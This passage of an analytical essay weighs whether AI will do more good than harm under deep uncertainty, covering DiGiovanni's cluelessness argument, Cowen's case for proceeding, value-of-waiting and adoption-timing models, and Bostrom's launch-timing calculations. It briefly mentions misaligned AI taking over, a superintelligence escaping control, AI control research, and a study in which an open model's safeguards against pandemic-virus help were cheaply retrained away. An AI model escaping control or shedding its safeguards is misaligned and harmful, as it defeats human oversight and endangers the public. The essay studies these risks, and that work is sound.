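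He admits that he cannot prove the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough for his conclusion, which rests largely on intuition. He is even inclined to believe that the malaria charity is better. But he lacks a theory of choice that supports this belief without understating how uncertain the distant future is.

The rule also has a drawback, which Mogensen illustrates with two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. One pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the chance of rain could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so the rule permits a person to refuse the first bet and then the second. Someone who assigned rain a single probability would always take at least one. This is some reason to distrust the rule, though it doesn't show that we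 have good grounds for choosing a single probability.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

We can at least name the effects that make bed nets hard to assess. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, part of a series of essays, is concerned with effects that nobody has conceived of, or that we can conceive of only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which AI uses everything it can reach to make paperclips and one in which it leaves people 1 per cent. DiGiovanni calls this problem unawareness. A later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives three premises:

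1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone it affects, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect that the idealised value of one act would be higher than, lower than or equal to that of the other.
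3. Our understanding is that coarse for any two acts.

It follows that concern for the good of everyone, at all times and places, gives us no reason to prefer one act over another. We would still have other reasons for choosing, such as honesty and compassion.

Most of the difficulty is in the third premise. DiGiovanni argues that the possibilities we have thought of are probably a biased sample, because people who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, and because people's ideas depend on what they happen to read. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy for AI might help a misaligned system take over. That should affect how they think about the dangers they haven't discovered, but nobody knows by how much. Dividing the future into finer categories helps only a little, because each category still contains very different futures.

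DiGiovanni applies the argument to AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He supposes that this work could change the probability of rogue AI taking over the future by −2 to +1 percentage points, and the probability of benevolent people shaping the future by −0.5 to +1 points. The work could backfire by speeding up AI or by making companies complacent.

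To see what these ranges imply, suppose a future under benevolent people is worth 100, one under rogue AI is worth 0 and any other is worth 50. In the best case, the probability of rogue AI falls by two percentage points, with one point going to benevolent people and one to other futures, for a gain of 1.5. In the worst case, it rises by one point, drawn equally from the other two, for a loss of 0.75. Whether the expected effect is good or bad is therefore indeterminate, even if everyone agrees that rogue AI is the worst outcome. DiGiovanni doubts that it is the worst, because some people's values are frightening too.

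He says he pulled his numbers "out of thin air", because no evidence supports narrower ranges. But the worst-case loss depends on assuming that AI control could do that much damage, so the example illustrates the third premise but gives it little support. Greaves, in work with MacAskill that DiGiovanni quotes, thinks no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how badly these efforts could backfire.

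Some critics reply that the good and bad effects we haven't thought of should cancel, as they do in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery should change our view of what remains undiscovered, so we can't assume exact symmetry. In the comments below his summary, Robi Rahman objected that if discoveries reveal which way our estimates are biased, we should correct the estimates. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, with no clear total. The central disagreement is over how to treat that unclear total. It isn't the same as a total of zero, but many people think a rational person with no reason to lean either way should treat it as zero.

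### Precise but fragile probabilities

Gregory Lewis, another critic, would keep single probabilities but describe them as fragile, meaning that we expect them to change when we think harder or learn more. Suppose we give a good outcome a probability of 0.55, but expect a year of research to move it to either 0.4 or 0.7, with equal chances. With stakes of +1 and −1, the expected value today is still +0.1. The range is the same as in the imprecise case, but Lewis would treat it as a forecast of future opinions, so the expected value has a definite sign for now. On this view, complex cluelessness is mostly a reason to study the largest uncertainties instead of refining estimates of smaller, more familiar effects.

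Lewis argues that people make better decisions with precise estimates, and that forecasters who predict difficult political events better than chance have some claim to predict distant consequences better than chance too. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that people can predict consequences over the whole future better than chance, and that their guesses may reflect their biases more than the truth.

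The evidence on long-range forecasting partly supports each of them. The specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study showed some skill at predicting which countries would become nuclear powers, but hardly any at predicting border changes. Nobody has tested such skill over centuries, and an expected value of +0.1 is a poor basis for confidence if it depends on an untested guess.

### Influence that fades

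In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how quickly our predictable influence on the future fades. Unlike ripples on a pond, an act's actual effects may last for ever and even grow, but our reason to expect them to be good rather than bad becomes weaker.

In Tarsney's model, an act makes it more likely that the world is in a good state, such as one in which humanity survives. Each year, some unrelated event has a probability r of making the act irrelevant, either by ending the good state or by bringing it about anyway. If the good state is worth v more per year than the alternative, a successful act has an expected total value of about v/r. That is 100 years' worth of benefits if r is 1 per cent a year, and 1,000 years' worth if r is 0.1 per cent. This is similar to discounting the future, except that r reflects how long our influence lasts,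 not how much future people matter.

Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space, so that the yearly benefit grows with the cube of time. The total benefit is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by 10 multiplies the total by 10,000. He finds that distant effects tend to dominate the expected value if we are willing to rely on very small probabilities of enormous gains. On some worldviews, they dominate only because of those small probabilities.

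The model is a good answer to the claim that the distant future must outweigh every other consideration, since a high enough r keeps the value of distant effects small. It is less helpful with complex cluelessness, because it assumes we know which state is better and which one the act makes more likely. If v could be either positive or negative, dividing it by r changes its size but doesn't tell us its sign.

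### Whether doubt makes every choice impossible

If conflicting reasons about the future were enough to make us clueless, we would be clueless about nearly everything. Greaves points out that reasons conflict in the same way when a government decides whether to go to war and when a person decides whether to have children or give up caffeine. Most people accept some arbitrariness in such choices, and those who cannot decide whenever the arguments are inconclusive seem to be making a mistake. She suggests that people who feel paralysed about charity may be making the same mistake, or that her account may not have identified what troubles them.

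DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. In everyday decisions, we understand the causes fairly well and have often been right before, so the comparison doesn't depend on how we fill in the missing details. We are much less familiar with the effects on all people for all time. This is a fair answer, but it makes the third premise a judgement about how severe our ignorance is, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

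In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. One entry, *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), tested the argument with simulations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori chose the line of criticism and reproduced the results.

The first simulation offered ten projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. Each of the 300 runs lasted 500 rounds, and agents learned from the results of whatever they tried. An agent with precise probabilities gained 661 on average. An agent with imprecise probabilities stayed with the safe option whenever a comparison was indeterminate, so it never tried a project, learned nothing and gained nothing. A third agent had the same imprecise probabilities but chose at random among the options that no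 other option clearly beat, and it gained 670. Imprecise probabilities therefore reduced gains substantially only when the agent treated them as a reason not to act. In a second simulation, without feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

The essay's third model compares exploring an unfamiliar area with staying away forever. Staying away yields 1 unit per period. Exploring yields 2 units per period if the area is good, and a single loss of 50 if it is bad, after which the explorer retreats. With 500 periods to go, exploring is better if the area has more than a 9 per cent chance of being good. Exploring is therefore better even for someone who thinks this chance could be anywhere from 15 to 90 per cent. In this model, a plan to try things and adapt can be better than inaction even when single acts are incomparable.

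DiGiovanni replied that he had never claimed inaction was the default, only that impartial concern does not favour any option. He added that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse the sign, which the third model requires, and that nobody knows how many periods remain. Uncertainty about the number of periods matters even within the model. With only 100 left, exploring is better only if the chance of success is above 34 per cent, so someone unsure whether 100 or 500 remain is back in an indeterminate position. The simulations are good evidence against refusing to act where people can learn from results, but they do not settle what to think about effects nobody will observe.

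Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and did not significantly change the minds of its three judges, including DiGiovanni. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that some comparisons are possible even when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose one option yields 10 if an event happens, a second yields 10 if it doesn't, and a third always yields 4. If the event's probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, neither of the first two options has a higher expected value than the third across the whole range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 5 whatever the probability is, so the third option is definitely worse than the coin toss.

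Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours one option. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing a range of −0.2 to +0.4 with an option known to be worth exactly zero gives 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about a third. A result of 1 would mean that the whole range was at or above zero. The judge Jesse Clifton doubted that people can locate the edges of their ranges well enough to use such a measure. Both proposals weaken the claim that no comparison is ever justified, but neither shows whether a particular effort to influence AI is good.

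### From one act to a whole technology

Nearly all of this literature is about single acts, such as a donation or a career in AI safety. Judging AI's overall effect is a different problem, and in one respect an easier one. DiGiovanni separates doubt about whether an act will change the world in the intended way from doubt about whether that change would be good. Someone who works on AI control faces both doubts, but someone judging AI as a whole can take its arrival as given and does not need to know whether one researcher will speed it up or slow it down. A person can therefore be clueless about the value of a job at an AI company and still have a justified view about whether AI will do more good than harm.

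Simple cluelessness applies to a whole technology too, but it is still harmless. Different people will be born with AI than without it, and we have no reason to expect that difference to favor either outcome. Whether a large event actually turns out well may also depend less on chance than it does for a trivial act. Both reshuffle future generations, but the large event's direct benefit could be big enough to stand out against the resulting random effects. Greaves notes that Tyler Cowen considers cancellation an adequate answer to cluelessness for "big" actions, though she disagrees.

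Complex cluelessness applies fully to AI, because there are specific reasons to expect AI to prevent catastrophes and specific reasons to expect it to cause them. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,000 units, and the evidence allows any probability from 1 to 10 per cent both for AI destroying humanity and for AI saving it from something else. The balance of the two then lies between −90 and +90. If AI's ordinary benefits are worth 50, the expected net impact lies between −40 and +140, so its sign is indeterminate. If further evidence narrowed both ranges to between 1 and 4 per cent, the balance would lie between −30 and +30, and the expected net impact would lie between +20 and +80. The question can therefore be answered in principle even with imprecise probabilities, provided the ranges are narrow enough relative to the size of the effects we can predict.

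Unawareness is a stronger objection to judgements about all of time than to those about the next few decades. People in 1954 could not have listed all of nuclear power's effects, but within a few decades researchers could compare its death rate with that of coal. Similar evidence about medicine, wages and accidents may eventually support a judgement about AI's first decades. We could infer much less from it about the following thousand years, when the largest gains and losses could occur.

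Tarsney's model suggests that how much the distant future matters depends on whether AI makes its effects permanent. If later generations can undo what AI does, our predictable influence fades and the nearer effects carry more weight. If AI causes extinction or lets one group make its values permanent, r is close to zero and the effects hardly fade. The effects of extinction are the easier of the two to predict, since there would be no people left. But how bad extinction would be depends on whether the future it prevented would have been good, and DiGiovanni thinks our understanding is too coarse to judge that.

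## What to do when the balance is unknown

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI even if nobody can say whether to expect more good than harm from it. Some people treat this uncertainty as a reason to go ahead, and others as a reason to stop.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead in a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). His argument runs like this:

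1. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what changes they would bring, and nobody can predict AI's effects beyond the short term either.
2. The right response to predictions of catastrophe is therefore "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely.
3. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change, but that period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. Keeping things as they are is not an option.
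4. AI offers immense benefits, including help with other existential risks, and could prolong American power. If America waits, it may get a Chinese version instead.
5. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen expects the plunge to do some harm. Printing also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He supports alignment research and has funded some. He also argues that pessimists deserve particular distrust, because destroying things is easier than creating them. That makes stories of disaster easier to tell than stories in which society keeps working, and people who argue about the distant future for long enough become gloomy. This is a good reason to discount vivid stories of doom, but people also miss dangers they haven't imagined, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did.

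### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and tested three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

We have no record of past alien starships, or of machines more intelligent than people, so the rarity of threats to everyone's survival does not justify assuming that the risk is low until there is strong evidence for it. Choosing a substitute for that record leads to reference class tennis, in which people argue over which past cases to use. Listing extinction as one of 100 possible outcomes does not make its probability 1 per cent. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but thinking of more peaceful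 motives does not make their ship any safer. A danger can also be real before anyone has proved it. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander put his own estimate of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and said that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50 per cent. This rule has the same fault as counting scenarios. Someone who knew nothing would have to give 50 per cent to AI killing everyone, 50 per cent to AI killing exactly half of us and 50 per cent to AI killing nobody, which adds up to 150 per cent. But Alexander is right that Cowen needs some estimate, because "a distant possibility" could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent.

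The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with Cowen about almost every other technology, replied that his fears do not depend on a specific scenario. If people build machines that are smarter and faster than humans and easy to copy, he expects the machines to end up in control and most of the resulting futures to be bad. Doubting any one scenario does not answer this argument, although the argument still relies on a disputed claim about what such machines would do. Mowshowitz also rejected the idea that the end of stasis is a reason to hurry. He compared the situation to a plane that everyone must eventually board and that might not land safely, and said he would work on aircraft safety first.

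The philosopher Justin Weinberg wrote in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* that saying AI will be as unpredictable as fire or printing "is itself a bold prediction".

### What the argument needs besides uncertainty

Radical agnosticism applies to AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so it gives no reason to go ahead. Cowen reaches his conclusion through the third and fourth steps, which are predictions. He also writes that with the coming technological change "the good will considerably outweigh the bad", so he is not agnostic about its net effect.

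The end of stasis shows that a world without AI is not safe, but not that such a world is worse than one with AI, or how fast to develop it. The premise about China depends on how close China is and whether an agreement is possible. Cowen dismissed cooperation in 2023 by pointing to the weakness of the United Nations and the war in Ukraine, and he has not softened since. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, he warned that America's enemies would not put brakes on AI. Later that year, he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow it.

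He may be right about rivalry, but the argument still needs numbers. Mowshowitz imagines that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of dying if America builds AI quickly and a 75 per cent chance if China builds it. He does not endorse these figures. If they were correct and there were no other options, America should race, but it would also have an overwhelming reason to look for an alternative.

Cowen has become more specific about the benefits he expects. In a keynote, *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he says that human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. After 30 years, people would be about 16 per cent richer than without AI. But if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes, that gain justifies only about a 2 per cent risk of death. Unless AI also lengthens lives, Cowen's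 case therefore holds only if the risk of catastrophe is small, which agnosticism cannot establish.

He has also challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that they have, and that their advice to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia paid off well. Enthusiasts and worriers both expect AI to become extremely powerful, and most investors care more about that than about whether the chance of extinction is 5 or 85 per cent. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so share prices are little guide to that risk.

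Arguments for a halt should meet the same test. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, quotes an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, so that laboratories could agree on rules that would make AI safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". But a lack of proof that AI is safe does not show that stopping is safer. A halt must also leave people better off than going ahead would, and opponents of nuclear power overlooked this when the alternative to reactors was coal.

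It also matters who stops. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander in rejecting calls for AI companies to stop unilaterally. Decker argues that less careful rivals would catch up, and that a company needs a lead to take expensive precautions. (Mechanize, which aims to automate work, sponsored his post, though he says it had no influence on his views.) This is a good objection to one company stopping, but not to a halt that binds everybody. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, objects to any pause, arguing that investors would lose their enthusiasm and progress might be very hard to restart, but this prediction about markets is uncertain.

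In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Anyone who accepts that figure has a strong reason to want a halt, but the reason is the high estimate, not the lack of knowledge.

### What waiting is worth

Uncertainty can be a reason to wait if waiting will reduce it. Suppose a technology will bring either a gain of 100 or a loss of 100, with even odds. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, the same as never going ahead. Suppose also that waiting brings a loss of 10 and produces a signal, such as the result of a safety test, that is right 80 per cent of the time.

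Half the time the signal is favourable, and the technology then has an 80 per cent chance of being good. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The other half of the time the signal is unfavourable, so we stay out and get 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20.

If the signal is right with probability a, waiting is worth 100 × (a − 0.5) − 10, which is positive only if the signal is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

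The value of waiting also depends on what we believed beforehand and how large the loss could be.

| Chance of the gain | Size of the loss | Going ahead now | Waiting for the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| 90% | 1,000 | −10 | 42 |

In the second row, the technology is likely to be good even after an unfavourable signal, so we would go ahead whatever the signal was and lose 10 for nothing. In the third row, the chance of a loss is the same, but the loss is so large that even a fallible signal is valuable. Two people who agree that AI will probably turn out well can therefore disagree about waiting if they disagree about how bad the worst case is.

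Rivalry makes waiting less attractive. In the earlier example with even odds and a loss of 100, let r be the chance that someone else launches the technology while we wait. If their version is as good as ours, its expected value is 0, and waiting is worth (1 − r) × 30 − 10, which is positive as long as r is below two-thirds. If their version is worse, with an expected value of −20, waiting is worthwhile only if r is below 40 per cent. Cowen's point about China can therefore defeat the case for waiting, but only if a rival is likely enough to launch first.

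### Whether the answer can come in time

The example assumes that we can still say no once the signal arrives. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) doubted that we usually can. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know its social effects. By the time the effects appear, the technology is often so embedded in the economy that it is hard to control. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control", and it is also known as the Collingridge dilemma.

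Suppose that in the example the signal is 60 per cent accurate after two years, and there is a 90 per cent chance that people can still refuse the technology. After five years the figures are 80 and 60 per cent, and after ten years they are 95 and 20 per cent. We multiply the chance that people can still refuse by the value of the signal. Before we subtract any losses from the delay, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 after two years, 0.6 × 30 = 18 after five and 0.2 × 45 = 9 after ten. The best of the three times to decide is after five years, when the evidence is still incomplete.

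Some entrenched technologies are harder to give up than others. The world gave up chlorofluorocarbons after chemists discovered the danger, partly because manufacturers found substitutes, but it has found fossil fuels much harder to give up. Collingridge therefore advised people to worry less about prediction and to make decisions that they can reverse or correct. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* repeats this advice for AI, and observes that no major jurisdiction has banned research into general AI. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma?* recommends experiments in which regulators and developers work together from an early stage. Utah's trial of an AI that prescribes acne treatments fits, because doctors check every early prescription and the state can end the trial.

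But a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. If a superintelligence escaped control, people would get a perfectly accurate signal too late to act on it, which is the problem Irving's title describes.

### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly a society should adopt a risky technology if the society learns about the danger over time. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one.

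In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent. A disaster would cost between one and five times a sector's output each year, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, it is best to adopt it everywhere over about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8 per cent, over almost 60.

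If the damage in a disaster would exceed the technology's benefit, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, odd as it seems. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. If the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth favours faster adoption.

The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from it at first. By their formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower case and about nine in the faster one. AI that is already much better than existing methods at some tasks would justify an earlier start. They also assume that people care only about average outcomes, and they admit a "huge amount of uncertainty" about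 the true values.

Gans disputes a different assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger simply because time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if harms appear only in use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the first period is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. Using AI in that period reveals whether it is harmful. If people can then abandon it if it is, the second period is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The total is +0.5, so using AI to find out is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. If they cannot abandon it, the total is −0.4.

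Each model is right about a different kind of harm. Researchers can't find out in a laboratory how AI will affect wages or friendships, but before releasing an AI system they can test whether it helps people make a virus. Learning through use is a poor method for irreversible harms, and Gans agrees that there is a case for caution about them.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies are likely to adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The best remedy is a tax set separately for each sector, but this requires a lot of information. A simpler remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

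### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence considers a single launch instead of gradual adoption, and counts only people who already exist. In the simplest version, these people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

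But people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's model, each person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a year's delay. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks. The last column, which follows from his formula, shows how far the risk should fall before a launch.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Launch once the risk is |
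|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |

Each year of delay removes a share of the remaining risk. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth, a year's delay reduces it by two percentage points. People also have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but this matters only in the 80 per cent of cases in which the launch would have succeeded, so it offsets the gain by about two points. If the risk is below 20 per cent, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

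These results depend heavily on how much future years of life are discounted. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, it is best to wait 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. Bostrom also notes that if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90 per cent without superintelligence, waiting 50 years could make sense. He doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is.

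Counting future generations changes the answer much more. Binder's essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares AI risk with the other extinction risks humanity faces while it waits. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce AI risk by only as much as the other risks add in a year. If those other risks are 0.1 per cent a year, and AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until AI risk is roughly 1 per cent. Bostrom's calculation for existing people gives eight months. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

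In his more detailed models, Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the real thing. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests help in these models. They would catch a terrible system but might easily approve a fairly dangerous one. If the chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, a system with an 80 per cent risk has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing three tests in a row. The chance is 51 per cent for a system with a 20 per cent risk and 73 per cent for one with a 10 per cent risk.

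The plan also requires someone to be willing and able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead, but he says any such lead is now only a few months. Government bans could last longer, but they might push research into secret military programmes. If chips kept improving during a ban, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden.

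In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent. But Bostrom does not endorse counting only existing people, and his numbers show how much of the case for speed depends on excluding everyone else.

### Outcomes that people can change

Whether AI does more good than harm depends partly on what people do, but most of these models treat the danger as a fact to discover. A technology might bring a gain of 40 if it is easy to control and a loss of 60 if it is hard. At even odds, its expected net impact is −10. If research raises the chance of keeping control to 70 per cent, the expected net impact becomes 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = +10.

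Whether AI will do more good than harm depends partly on policy, so a forecast is incomplete unless it specifies the policy. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that how vulnerable the world is to dangerous inventions depends on the ideas and institutions that guide research. His example is Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb. Rotblat later led the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which Nielsen credits with helping to bring about the nuclear treaties. We can't rerun history to check how much difference the conferences made, and no single person chooses the policy for AI. But anyone who treats AI's effects as fixed will underrate efforts to improve them.

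### Policies that suit many estimates

If people can't agree on the risk, they can look for policies that do reasonably well whichever estimate is right. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units and AI would otherwise bring a gain of 50. A programme of vaccines, better ventilation and stronger computer security costs 0.5 units and removes a tenth of the risk. A permanent halt removes all of the risk but also the gain. The table compares both policies with going ahead with AI and taking neither measure.

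| Risk of catastrophe | Protective programme | Permanent halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.4 | −49 |
| 1% | +0.55 | −39.5 |
| 10% | +10 | +55 |

The programme is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.5 per cent, and it wastes very little if the risk is lower. The halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 5 per cent. But a policy that suits many estimates may not be the best for any of them. At a 10 per cent risk, the programme leaves nine-tenths of the danger in place, so someone with Irving's estimate would find it far too weak.

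Nielsen's model for such protection is fire safety. Societies use safer materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, which protect people whatever started the fire. They don't try to make matches that can't burn down houses. Nielsen thinks safeguards inside AI models are much weaker, because people can remove them. In one study he cites, retraining an open language model to give far more help with making pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars.

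This kind of protection is expensive. In 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, or roughly $1,000 per American. Nielsen doubts that companies will provide enough protection. Airlines have cut deaths per passenger about fiftyfold in 50 years because everyone sees a crash and knows which airline it was. Markets did much worse with asbestos, whose harm took decades to appear, and with air pollution, which harms people who are not customers. He expects many of AI's harms to resemble these, so governments would have to pay for protection or require it.

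Requirements also have drawbacks. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules can divert effort into paperwork without reducing the danger. Anyone who believes that the expected value of every policy is indeterminate will doubt even that protective technologies are good on balance, because knowing how to stop a virus may also help someone design one.

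Protection against rare attacks also tends to require surveillance, which gives power to whoever runs it. Nielsen considers this a serious danger, because a system built to catch terrorists could serve a dictator just as well. He hopes cryptography can help, for example by letting companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences without seeing the orders. But he says nobody yet knows how to make such surveillance safe in general.
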